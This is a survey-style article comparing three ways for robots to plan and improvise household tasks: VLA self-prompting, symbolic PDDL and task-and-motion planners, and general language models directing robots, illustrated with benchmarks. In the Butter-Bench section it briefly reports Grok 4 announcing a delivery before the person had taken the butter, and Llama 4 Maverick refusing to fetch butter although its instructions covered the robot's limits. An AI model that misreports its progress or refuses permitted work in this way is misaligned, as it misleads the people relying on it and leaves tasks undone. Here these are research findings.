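| Both together, with text often omitted | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Full embodied chain-of-thought | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

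In simulation, a policy that wrote no reasoning before acting did as well as one that wrote out its full reasoning. On the real robot, the better of the two policies that wrote nothing achieved about 70% of the improvement from full reasoning. Much of the benefit therefore came from training. The content of the text also mattered, because replacing it with meaningless filler tokens made the policy worse than one with no text.

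π0.5 shows a similar pattern. Among the versions that Black and colleagues compared, one that had learned to predict subtasks but skipped this step while working came second only to the full system.

Written reasoning may still help robots improvise despite these results. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the text for the 90 simulated tasks varied so little that the network could absorb it. The real-robot data was more diverse, and there the policy trained with omitted text scored 17 points below full reasoning, mostly because it picked up the wrong objects or hit obstacles. If the gap grows with the variety of tasks, it should be larger for a task that nobody has demonstrated, since the network can't have absorbed steps it never saw. This is a guess, because all the tasks in the study were short. The omitted-text policy's eight-point lead over the other silent policy could also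 be chance, since each had only about 110 trials.

In the same study, some robots succeeded even though their written reasoning included mistaken or invented details, which is a small sign that policies don't always depend on what they write.

### Delay

The robot may have to wait while it writes out its steps. An embodied chain-of-thought policy generates about 350 tokens for each decision, compared with seven for OpenVLA. Even on a powerful data-centre chip with optimised software, it made only 1 to 1.2 decisions a second, while ordinary VLAs of the same design made three or four on a consumer graphics card.

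Engineers can avoid most of this delay by rewriting the text less often. Zawalski and colleagues found that keeping the high-level text for five steps made the policy 24% faster. Running two copies of the policy, one to update the plan and one to move the robot, made it 40% faster but doubled the computing power needed. Neither change lowered success in a small test of 25 trials.

π0.7 takes the second approach further. Its high-level policy and its image generator run alongside the movement policy, which always uses the latest text and pictures available. A new set of subgoal images takes 1.25 seconds, but the movement policy needs at most 127 milliseconds to produce a chunk and never waits for the others. The remaining cost is that the text can be out of date. For a moment after the potato rolls off the counter, the robot may still be following "place the sweet potato in the basket". A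 delay of a second hardly matters in a five-minute chore, unless something is falling or spilling.

### Wrong steps carried out faithfully

A mistake in the text can do more damage when the text has more control over the robot's movements. When Zawalski and colleagues asked their robot for a screwdriver, the policy labelled a hammer as the screwdriver and reached for it. An observer could see the cause in the text, but not from the movement alone. But a person can correct such a mistake only if they are watching and know the right answer, and much of the purpose of a robot that improvises is to work without that supervision.

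*When Reasoning Helps Action* proposes an automatic check called TRUST. While the model is still writing, a small added component uses the images and the unfinished text to estimate whether the reasoning will be correct, and the system can steer the reasoning before the robot moves. The paper also describes an earlier method, Do What You Say, which compares several candidate movements and selects those that follow the written plan. This helps when the plan is right and the movement strays from it, but it would make the robot carry out a wrong plan more reliably.

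A learned check is also weaker on new tasks, because it must judge plans unlike those it trained on. Suppose the model skips a step and writes "place the sweet potato in the basket" while the fryer is still closed. The sentence is fluent, names the right objects and belongs in the plan, so both the model and the check may accept it. The robot would then push the potato against the closed fryer. A model that learned to write steps by imitation will usually include opening the fryer first, but it contains no explicit rule that the fryer must be open.

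## The view that an explicit symbolic planner should choose the steps

A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions, using written rules about when each action is possible and what it changes. A single rule can forbid placing food in a closed air fryer, a safeguard that a self-prompting robot lacks. Supporters of this view want the planner to choose the steps, with learned policies or conventional motor control handling only the movements.

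Supporters of symbolic planners argue mainly that a new goal requires a new search, not new demonstrations. Ten objects that can each be in any of six places have about 60 million possible arrangements. Nobody could demonstrate how to reach them all, but a few rules about opening, picking up, placing and closing cover every arrangement that those actions can produce. Unlike imitation, planning with these rules also guarantees that each action in the plan will be possible when its turn comes, provided the rules are right and the search starts from a correct description of the scene.

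### Finding the air fryer plan by hand

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Shakey, the first robot with a planner, used a system called STRIPS, which *LOOP* (Virwani and Suryawanshi, 2025) dates to 1971. The standard notation today is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), from 1998, which splits a problem into two files. The domain file holds the rules for the actions, and the problem file lists the objects in the scene, the starting facts and the goal conditions.

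A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as "the fryer is closed". An action's preconditions are the facts it requires, and its effects are the facts it adds or removes. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, write the two rules of the game as

$$\mathcal{A}(s)=\{a\mid \mathrm{pre}(a)\subseteq s\},\qquad T(s,a)=\big(s\setminus\mathrm{del}(a)\big)\cup\mathrm{add}(a)$$

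The first rule makes an action $a$ available in a state $s$ only if the facts in $s$ include all of $a$'s preconditions. The second gives the next state, which is $s$ minus the facts that $a$ removes, plus the facts that it adds.

Four actions are enough to describe a one-armed robot using an air fryer. In the table, $x$ is a fryer or a drawer, $o$ is an object the robot can carry, and $p$ is any place that can hold it. The counter is also a place and always counts as open.

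| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open $x$ | $x$ is closed, the hand is empty | $x$ is open | $x$ is closed |
| Pick up $o$ from $p$ | $o$ is in $p$, $p$ is open, the hand is empty | The hand holds $o$ | $o$ is in $p$, the hand is empty |
| Place $o$ in $p$ | The hand holds $o$, $p$ is open | $o$ is in $p$, the hand is empty | The hand holds $o$ |
| Close $x$ | $x$ is open, the hand is empty | $x$ is closed | $x$ is open |

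In PDDL, the third row looks like this:

```
(:action place
  :parameters (?o ?p)
  :precondition (and (holding ?o) (is-open ?p))
  :effect (and (in ?o ?p) (hand-empty) (not (holding ?o))))
```

At the start, the potato is on the counter, the fryer is closed and the hand is empty. The goal is to have the potato in the fryer and the fryer closed. The only possible first actions are opening the fryer and picking up the potato.

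Suppose the search tries picking up the potato first. The robot's hand is now full, so it can't open the fryer, and the potato can't go in while the fryer is closed. The only possible action is to put the potato back on the counter. That returns to the starting state, so the search abandons this branch.

If the robot opens the fryer first, it can then pick up the potato or close the fryer again, which also leads back to the start. With the potato in hand and the fryer open, it can place the potato inside. Its hand is then empty, so the robot can close the fryer, and both goal conditions hold. The result is the familiar sequence of open, pick up, place and close. This order follows from the preconditions, without a rule that puts opening before picking up. The problem has only six reachable states.

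Now suppose the potato is in a closed drawer. The rules stay the same, and only the facts in the problem file change. Picking up the potato is no longer possible at the start, because the drawer is closed. The shortest plan now has five actions:

1. Open the drawer.
2. Open the fryer.
3. Pick up the potato from the drawer.
4. Place the potato in the fryer.
5. Close the fryer.

The search can find a plan that combines a drawer with an air fryer even if the robot has no demonstration that includes both. It plans only for the listed goal conditions, so this plan leaves the drawer open because nobody listed a closed drawer among them.

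### The cost of searching

A planner can't visit all 60 million arrangements, so most planners estimate how far an arrangement is from the goal and explore the most promising ones first. Many planners are also complete, meaning that they find a plan if one exists, given enough time.

Symbolic planning can take too long. Du, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints*, report that LAMA, a leading planner, took over 100 seconds on a difficult 15-by-15 maze in which the robot had to move obstacles out of its way. An earlier method called Flax cut this to about 24 seconds by learning which objects a plan was likely to involve and leaving out the rest. But if Flax leaves out an essential object, the reduced problem has no solution. Du and colleagues trained their network on the reduced problems that its own predictions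 created, which lowered planning time by a further 57% and failures by 80%.

The method was also tested on a four-legged robot with an arm. One real-world task, moving a container past bottles and boxes, took 51 skills in the right order. Demonstrating such a sequence for every arrangement of the obstacles would be tedious. But a valid plan doesn't make the skills reliable, and the robot had to retry those that failed.

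### Checking what the arm can reach

The four rules allow the robot to pick up the potato whenever its hand is empty and the drawer is open. But a real arm might not fit into the drawer, or a jar might block the only good grasp. Task and motion planning (TAMP) therefore searches for the steps together with the grasps, positions and paths that make each step physically possible.

TiPToP, a system that Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, built for real robot arms, works in four stages:

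1. Neural networks estimate the scene's three-dimensional shape and suggest grasps from a pair of camera images. A VLM names the objects and turns the request into a symbolic goal.
2. A symbolic planner lists several plan skeletons, which are sequences of actions with blanks for the grasps, resting places, joint angles and paths.
3. The system fills the blanks with a large batch of guesses and adjusts them until it finds a set without collisions, unstable placements or positions beyond the arm's reach.
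4. The robot follows the resulting path.

In one example, someone asks the robot to put a packet of peanut butter crackers on each of two trays, but a drinks can blocks every grasp on one packet. The shortest skeletons try to pick up the crackers immediately and fail the physical checks, while longer ones move the can first. The can doesn't appear in the request, so the extra step comes from geometry, just as the extra drawer step came from a precondition.

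PDDLStream, another TAMP system, calls separate programs to propose grasps, check for collisions and find paths during the symbolic search (Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models*).

TiPToP uses no robot training data, yet an outside team found that it did at least as well as a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. This is impressive for a system assembled from existing parts, but much of the testing involved picking up and placing objects, which requires choosing few steps. TiPToP also captures the scene only once, before the robot moves, and Shen and colleagues traced most of its failures to grasps that slipped while the robot followed its path without camera feedback.

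### Where the facts come from

Someone or something must still write the problem file. Liu and colleagues gave this job to GPT-4, OpenAI's best language model in 2023. An expert wrote the domain file once. Given one worked example, GPT-4 then translated an English description of a new problem into PDDL for a planner to solve.

The LLM+P paper tested its method on seven kinds of problem, with 20 tasks each. When GPT-4 wrote the plan itself, it was correct in 30% of the block-stacking tasks and 25% of the storage tasks, compared with 90% and 85% for LLM+P. Both methods scored zero on a floor-painting puzzle. Without a worked example, LLM+P solved nothing. In one such attempt, GPT-4 used a fact called "empty" that the domain file didn't contain and left out the fact that one of the blocks was on the table. These scores are now mostly of historical interest, since newer models plan much better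 without a symbolic search, but the division of work between language model and planner has lasted.

LLM+P needs a written description of the scene, whereas a robot has only images. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) uses a VLM to read the facts from a picture by filling in a kind of form. The VLM first lists the objects and their types, then fills in relations such as "on" or "holding". Each slot accepts only objects of the right type from that list. This rules out misspelt names and impossible combinations, but the VLM can still record the red block as being on the wrong tower. The developers supply the list of relations and up to ten examples.

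SYMBOLIZER can also plan without written preconditions and effects. A simulator produces the states that can follow from the current one, and the search usually favours the state with the fewest unmet goal conditions. This saves the work of writing rules but requires a simulator that behaves enough like the real scene.

### Search compared with direct planning

Azirar and colleagues compared this search with a VLM that generated the whole plan at once from the opening image. The tests included the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

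| Simulated test | VLM reads facts, then search | VLM writes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, flat drawings | 95% | 40% |
| Hanoi, flat drawings | 100% | 40% |
| Hanoi with coloured disks | 100% | 12% |
| Blocks, three-dimensional scenes | 100% | 44% |
| Hanoi, three-dimensional scenes | 70% | 20% |
| Kitchen | 60% | 40% |

Letting a VLM guide the search as well made no difference in five of the six tests, so the benefit came from searching systematically over the facts the VLM had extracted. The advantage was smallest in the kitchen test, which most resembles a household robot's work and has small objects that are hard to tell apart.

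The baseline in this comparison was also weak because it couldn't observe the scene again after each action. In another benchmark, ViPlan, VLMs choose one action at a time. SYMBOLIZER solved 92% of ViPlan's easy household tasks, 88% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. The best published scores among more than 20 VLMs choosing the actions were 92%, 52% and 36%. The household tasks describe the scene in text, so they don't test reading from images, and no robot carried out any of these plans.

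Albinhassan and colleagues tested the whole chain from images to actions, again in simulation. In their system, a VLM first explores a home, opening cupboards and collecting facts relevant to the goal. A language model then writes a plan, but a program allows only words that continue a currently possible action. While the fryer is closed, for example, the model can't write "place the potato in the fryer". This prevents impossible steps that a learned check on written reasoning might miss.

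A possible action can still be useless, such as repeatedly opening and closing the fryer. The system therefore tries many continuations in its symbolic model and favours those that seem to lead closer to the goal. The table compares the system with VLMs that choose one action at a time from the current image. The comparison uses 200 tasks from VirtualHome and 134 from ALFWorld, two simulators of household chores.

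| Model | VirtualHome, direct | VirtualHome, with planning | ALFWorld, direct | ALFWorld, with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 5.5% | 94.5% | 1.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 10.0% | 99.5% | 6.0% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 62.5% | 99.0% | 26.9% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | Not tested | 50.8% | Not tested |

In a separate test on ALFWorld with the 27-billion-parameter model, the gain came from combining the rules with the search. The combination reached 95.5%, compared with 32.3% for the rules without the search and 29.2% for the search without the rules. Extra written reasoning was no substitute, as the same model reached only 16.9% when it received the facts from the first phase and reasoned in writing before producing a plan.

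However, the planning system's developers gave it correct rules for every action, and a simple program took the goal from the benchmark's own symbolic labels, so the system never had to work out what a person meant. The simulators also carry out "open the fridge" as a single command, with no risk of a slipped or missed grasp. The results are strong evidence that search beats a VLM's unaided choices when the rules are known, but they don't show how often a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have the right rules. Gemini's 91% on VirtualHome suggests that search's advantage shrinks on easier tasks as models improve.

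### Task graphs with a memory

Some engineers want an explicit order of steps without a full planner. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a task graph, a diagram that gives each step an instruction, preconditions, and signs of success and failure that a camera can check. A separate memory records completed steps, and a VLA carries out the next one that is ready. The memory helps when a robot can't tell from the current image whether it has already loaded the fryer.

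The graph can also include steps for people to perform. In one example, the robot exposes a whiteboard and waits for a person to spray it. Once the cameras detect the change, the graph allows the robot to wipe the board.

Chavan and colleagues have not yet tested this system as a whole. Their 75 trials on a real robot tested a visual cue that marks where the VLA should put an instrument. A version of π0.5 trained to expect a coloured ring in the image succeeded in all 25 trials with the ring and 20 of 25 without it, and all five failures involved the wrong container. These results support using the cue, but they don't show whether the graph or the memory helps. A task graph is also less suited to improvisation than a planner because it describes one procedure and its branches, so putting the potato on a plate instead may require a different graph.

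### Valid plans from misread facts

A planner's plan is guaranteed to be correct only for the scene described in the problem file. If the vision-language model reads each of 20 facts correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, all 20 are right only about 67% of the time ($0.98^{20}\approx0.67$).

Azirar and colleagues found a similarly steep drop. When the model Mistral Small read flat drawings of blocks, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented items, was 0.97 for the relations between the blocks and 0.89 for the goals. Yet only 32% of the resulting problem files led to a successful plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored a perfect 1.0 on both, and all its files led to successful plans.

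The simple arithmetic is too pessimistic in some respects. Errors often occur together, for instance when one blocked view hides several objects, which leaves more scenes with no errors. Many facts also don't affect the plan, but an error in one that does can ruin it. If the VLM labels the closed fryer as open, the planner will omit the opening step, correctly given that input, and the robot will push the potato against the lid. If the VLM misses the potato, the planner finds no plan, which is a safer failure because the robot can look again.

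Supporters reply that a robot can collect better evidence before it plans. In Albinhassan and colleagues' system, a VLM observation, such as an object in a cupboard, enters the problem file only after several views or a successful interaction confirm it. With this check, misread or missing facts caused failures in about 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. A typical case was a fork that blended into the tabletop. Only 1% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the system obtained a usable set of facts.

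Tanaka and colleagues add an explicit decision about whether to proceed, gather more evidence or stop. When asked to make chicken soup, their simulated robot first opens the fridge and cupboards to find out what is there, and can't start cooking until this inspection stage ends. It completed more of the recipe than a similar system without the inspection stage. When the request included a carrot that wasn't in the kitchen, the robot could stop instead of continuing as if it were there. But the experiment assumed that the robot recognised every visible object perfectly, so it didn't test whether the method helps when the robot misidentifies something.

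A robot can also read the scene again after every action and make a new plan. This catches occasional misreadings, but a vision-language model that mistakes a particular fryer's closed lid for an open one may make the same mistake each time.

### Problems for which no plan exists

The second objection is that a planner can improvise only with the actions and facts in its model. It can put known actions in a new order and apply them to new objects, but it can't use anything the model leaves out. If the fryer's basket is missing, a person might use an ovenproof dish, but a planner whose rules mention only the basket will find no way to do the task.

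Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, give a formal account of such cases, named after a television character who escapes from danger with paper clips and rubber bands. Let $W$ be everything that a robot of a given kind could sense and do, and let $\Sigma$ be the smaller part that its current model covers. Write $R_W(s_0)$ and $R_\Sigma(s_0)$ for the states it could reach from the start $s_0$ with each of them. In slightly simplified notation, a goal $g$ poses a MacGyver problem if

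$$\exists\, s\in R_W(s_0):\ g\subseteq s\qquad\text{but}\qquad \nexists\, s\in R_\Sigma(s_0):\ g\subseteq s$$

The robot could reach the goal, but its model contains no plan for doing so. More searching won't help until the robot extends the model by observing, experimenting or taking advice. Ordinary planning can then find a way to reach the goal.

In one example, a robot has to tighten a screw but its screwdriver is missing. The robot can select a tool only if it is available and designed for the fastener. The model lists the screwdriver as suitable for screws but the coin only as an ordinary object, so no plan exists. If the robot adds the fact that the coin can turn the screw, and the coin reaches it, the robot can solve the problem with three existing actions: select the coin, engage it with the screw and tighten.

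Another example, which requires a bigger change, has the robot use a towel to move a block without touching it. The robot needs a new kind of fact (that one object covers another) and a new action (pushing an object along a surface). It can then cover the block with the towel and push both together.

Sarathy and Scheutz also prove that a program can always determine whether a problem is of this kind, although in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. The proof assumes a complete description of $W$, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen lacks. In practice, the robot learns only that its search has failed. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022) presents their definition alongside an older one by Olteteanu, who attributes the difficulty to how poorly a problem represents its objects. The coin example fits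 both definitions, because the robot's model includes the coin but not what it could be used for.

A language model that translates requests into goals can hide the fact that the planner cannot fulfill them. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports cases in which models wrote a goal although the available vocabulary couldn't express the request or the rules made it unachievable. If the vocabulary had no symbol for "crisp", a language model asked for a crisp potato might write the goal as a potato in the fryer. The planner would find a valid plan, and nothing would prompt the robot to extend its symbolic model.

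### Roles, new uses and learned rules

Planning with roles instead of named objects is a partial answer. *Search, Ground, Plan* (Vijayakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAB-TAMP, in which a model that understands images and text specifies what each object must be able to do. To stir coffee, for example, the robot needs something long that fits into the cup and reaches the bottom. The system checks the shapes of visible objects, and opens drawers and cupboards if none is suitable. It then assigns all the roles together, because using the only narrow spoon in a wide bowl may leave nothing that fits a small bowl.

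In simulation, the system completed 54% of 200 feasible trials. In the kitchen, where the necessary objects were hidden, it succeeded in 65% of trials, while three other systems that combine TAMP with such models never succeeded. In a living room with everything in view, it succeeded in 32%, while the others succeeded in 60% to 88%. Vijayakumar and colleagues suspect that it divided simple tasks into more roles than they needed. It also produced a plan in nearly half of the 120 trials in which the task was impossible.

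The system's physical checks still come from a fixed list. To replace the missing basket, it could look for a dish that has an opening and fits into the fryer. The kitchen checks don't cover heat resistance, so a plastic tub of the right size would pass them, and only the model's general knowledge could rule it out.

Other researchers have tried to extend the planner's options more directly. *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction* (2020) describes systems that use a database of object properties to find alternative uses for objects, and another system that discovers new actions. The paper itself focuses on robots that build the tool they are missing.

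The most general solution would be to learn the symbols. Du and colleagues distinguish methods that learn predicates, the types of fact a planner can use, from methods that turn low-level movements into skills with rules attached. A learned predicate such as "covered" is in effect a classifier that uses sensor readings to detect whether an object is covered.

The simplest way to learn a rule for an action is to compare the facts before and after each use. If the fryer changes from closed to open every time, that change is the effect. Facts that held before every successful use are candidates for preconditions, but some may be coincidences. If the counter was clean whenever the robot practised, the planner may treat a clean counter as a precondition and rule out opening the fryer when the counter is dirty. Dropping such conditions too early is also risky, because one that looks just as incidental,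 such as an empty hand, may be essential. Only experience in which one of these facts holds without the other can show which matters, so a planner that learns its rules needs varied data for much the same reason as a policy that learns by imitation.

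## The view that a general-purpose language model should direct the robot

A symbolic planner can't use a fact that is missing from its model of the world, for example that a plastic tub would melt in an air fryer. General-purpose language models have usually picked up such facts from text. Supporters of this view want a language model to interpret the request, choose each step and check the result, while other software controls the robot's movements. The person who coached π0.7 through loading the air fryer did much the same job as the language model would.

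In self-prompting, the robot's own model writes the steps, and that model has to be small enough to respond quickly. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* says that the largest widely used VLAs have about 15 billion parameters, while a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is estimated to have trillions. The larger model should contain more information about unusual appliances, and engineers can replace it with a better one without recording new demonstrations.

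SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that many humanoid robots already use one model to plan and a VLA to move. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and Elon Musk has described Grok as the future coordinator for Tesla's Optimus robots, according to Epoch AI.

### SayCan's rule for choosing the next step

A language model asked to help with a spilt drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless advice for a robot that can't operate one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this problem with a system called SayCan. They gave a language model a fixed list of skills with short descriptions, such as "pick up the sponge", and combined two estimates for each skill:

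$$\sigma^*=\arg\max_{\sigma}\;p(\sigma\mid\ell,\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)\;p(\text{success}\mid s,\sigma)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a skill, $\ell$ is the request, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ are the steps so far and $s$ is what the robot observes. The first factor is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next line of the plan. The second is the skill's chance of success if the robot starts it now. A separate network learned by trial and error to estimate this chance, receiving a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, adds it to the list of steps and repeats the calculation until the best choice is "done".

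Suppose the fryer is closed, the potato is on the counter and the robot's hand is empty. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Skill | Useful for the request | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the sweet potato in the basket | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Open the air fryer | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| Pick up the sweet potato | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Go to the sofa | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

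The robot would try to place a potato it isn't holding if it relied only on the language model, and would go to the sofa if it relied only on the success estimates. Multiplying the two scores makes opening the fryer the top choice.

However, the rule scores only the next step. If the language model assigned 0.28 instead of 0.20 to picking up the potato, the product would be 0.252, and a one-armed robot would pick up the potato first. Unlike a symbolic search, SayCan wouldn't detect this dead end before the robot moved, so it depends on the language model to rank the steps in a workable order.

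Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a real kitchen. SayCan performed nearly twice as well as versions without its success estimates. A better language model also improved the robot's results with no change to its skills, as supporters of this view expect.

### Reporting results back to the model

SayCan added each skill to the language model's list of completed steps whether or not the skill had succeeded. If a potato slipped from the robot's grip, the list still recorded it as picked up. Inner Monologue, another Google system from 2022, added feedback to the prompt as text, including whether the last skill had succeeded, which objects were in view and how people had answered questions. When the feedback showed that a grasp had failed, the language model could choose the same step again.

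Newer models can watch the robot directly. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (short for "embodied reasoning"), which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, takes in continuous video. It outputs only text (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026), so it needs other software to move a robot. Developers list a VLA, a navigation program or a web search as tools, and the model calls whichever one the next step needs (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). In one demonstration, it directs Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a popcorn snack.

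Google DeepMind says its latest robotics models can automate chores with hundreds of steps. Over that many steps even rare failures add up, so the robot has to notice and repair them. In one of the company's tests, ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and chose the right level 57.4% of the time. In another, it had to find the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3% and was off by just under a second on average.

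The second test is more relevant to deciding when to begin the next step. Many errors in the first test are probably harmless, because mistaking 50% progress for 70% rarely changes what the robot should do. But mistaking a nearly closed fryer for a closed one can make the robot begin the next step too early, and an average score doesn't show how often that happens.

### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a robot so simple that it needed no VLA. The robot, at the research company Andon Labs, was small and wheeled, with a camera and no arms. The models directed it with commands such as "drive", "rotate" and "take a photo". Three people who didn't know the tasks or the building in advance controlled the robot with the same commands. The table shows the best score by any of six models on each task, with five attempts per model.

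| Task | Best model score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the entrance and find the packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that a person has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the person confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Break a long route into legs of at most 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 100% |

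The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, compared with 95% for the people. A version of Gemini with extra training for robotics scored 27%, so the extra training didn't help here.

Some failures came from missing the purpose of a step. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and started back to its charger six seconds later, before the person could have taken the butter. Others came from poor knowledge of the robot's body. One model tried to drive the robot down a flight of stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions explained how the robot worked. Sharrock and colleagues point out that engineers can't list every physical limit of a more complicated robot in a prompt.

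The 60% result on route planning also overstates the models' ability. The models tended to choose points in a straight line through walls, and the researchers think the successful runs were luck, because the robot drifted round a corner after several failed moves.

All six models are now out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. But newer models still had trouble keeping track of their position in tests run at the AI company Anthropic in July 2026 (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, *Claude plays robotics*, 2026). On 11 simulated navigation tasks with a four-legged robot, the best model, Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. A compass reading improved the score of every model setting tested. When the models had to plan a whole walk from a map, they learned an easy L-shaped course after a few practice runs. On a harder course, neither Mythos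 Preview nor another recent Claude model succeeded once, even after 20 practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence and could not yet plan in general.

### Programs that the model writes

Choosing from a list of skills limits the model to the steps on the list. Code as Policies, a third Google project from 2022, had the language model write a short Python program instead. The program could call functions that found objects or moved the arm, and combine them with loops, conditions and arithmetic. To put the potato ten centimetres to the left of the fryer, the program could look up the fryer's position, subtract ten centimetres and pass the result to a "place" function. SayCan would have needed a specific skill for that placement.

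In November 2026, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim, a test of this approach. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes how nine models wrote and ran code to direct a simulated humanoid robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and could save instructions for later use. The final test changed the room layouts, the lighting and other details. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. The September version of Astra scored 46.1.

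All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. None put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. The robots had persistent trouble grasping objects and got boxes onto a shelf only by pressing them between their palms. The models had practised each task beforehand, so the benchmark measures how well their code works in new rooms more than whether they can do new tasks.

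Code can also make existing control tools more efficient. In an experiment by Robocurve, an independent robotics evaluator, Astra controlled robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original tools, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. New tools, developed with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Astra then succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median time of four minutes, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. The samples are small, but both tests used the same model. As with long action chunks, sending several commands together makes the robot slower to react.

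### Supervising a learned policy

A general model can also supervise a VLA at every movement. Berman and colleagues had the VLA MolmoAct propose each movement of a simulated arm, and a language model accept, adjust or replace it. On 40 standard LIBERO tasks, the robot performed substantially worse with every language model they tested than with MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than some older Claude models because it overruled good proposals too often.

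They then wrote three new tasks set in familiar LIBERO scenes, and MolmoAct failed all of them on its own. The strongest language models now helped a little, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of the tasks. Some older Claude models accepted about as many of MolmoAct's proposals on the new tasks as on the familiar ones, even though the proposals were much worse.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a general model can help a policy with requests outside its training. But it covers only three tasks, and the same arrangement made familiar work less reliable. A practical system would have to recognise unfamiliar requests and let the VLA handle the rest on its own. The results suggest that models got better at making this distinction from one generation to the next, but were still poor at it in July 2026.

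### Controlling the arm directly

General models have recently begun to move robots without a VLA. In Berman and colleagues' tests, a language model received camera images and force readings after each movement and chose the gripper's next movement. The best model, Mythos Preview, completed only 5.5% of LIBERO tasks. Understanding Robots reports that MolmoAct scored 86% on the same benchmark. Much of the difficulty was in judging positions. Mythos Preview's success on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could use a tool to move a marker over the gripper's camera image and read off the object and its distance.

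Robocurve's co-founder told Understanding Robots that success at placing a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. Astra also drove an arm in a test on PhAIL, a public leaderboard for real robots. Its reliability was 64.1% and it completed 0.45 tasks a minute, compared with 94.7% and 1.83 for human operators.

As of May 2026, the leaderboard's task was to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another (Arkhangelskiy, 2026, *PhAIL*). The human operators steered the same arm by remote control, so the comparison doesn't depend on differences between a robot arm and a human hand. Arkhangelskiy planned to add insertion and small-part assembly later, and the Astra test may have involved different work. In May, the best of four specialised policies took about seven times as long per operation as the operators, counting failures as lost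 time. Astra was about four times slower by its completion rate, but the two ratios aren't directly comparable. Moving objects between bins is also a routine, so a good score on this task is not evidence of improvisation.

*RoboDojo* (2026) comes closer to testing improvisation. Eight of its tasks give unfamiliar instructions that require skills the training data shows in other contexts. Astra briefly had the highest average score on the benchmark's 42 simulated tasks. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra did very well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and badly on precise ones, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised policies had the opposite pattern. A couple more precision tasks could have put another model first, so the difference in scores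 between the two kinds of task is more informative than the overall ranking. That difference fits the case for letting a general model choose the steps and a specialised policy carry them out.

### Finding a substitute tool

Language models may be especially useful when the obvious tool is missing. RoboTool, a 2023 system, used a language model in four stages to identify the important facts in a written description of the scene, make a plan, calculate positions and write the robot's code. In one task, a four-legged robot had to cross a gap between two sofas, and the system used a surfboard as a bridge.

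The same approach might handle a missing fryer basket, since the robot would need only a familiar skill to put an ovenproof dish in the fryer instead. But a model can mishandle an object even when it has information about it. In a separate experiment by Artificial Analysis, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once despite being told it was fragile.

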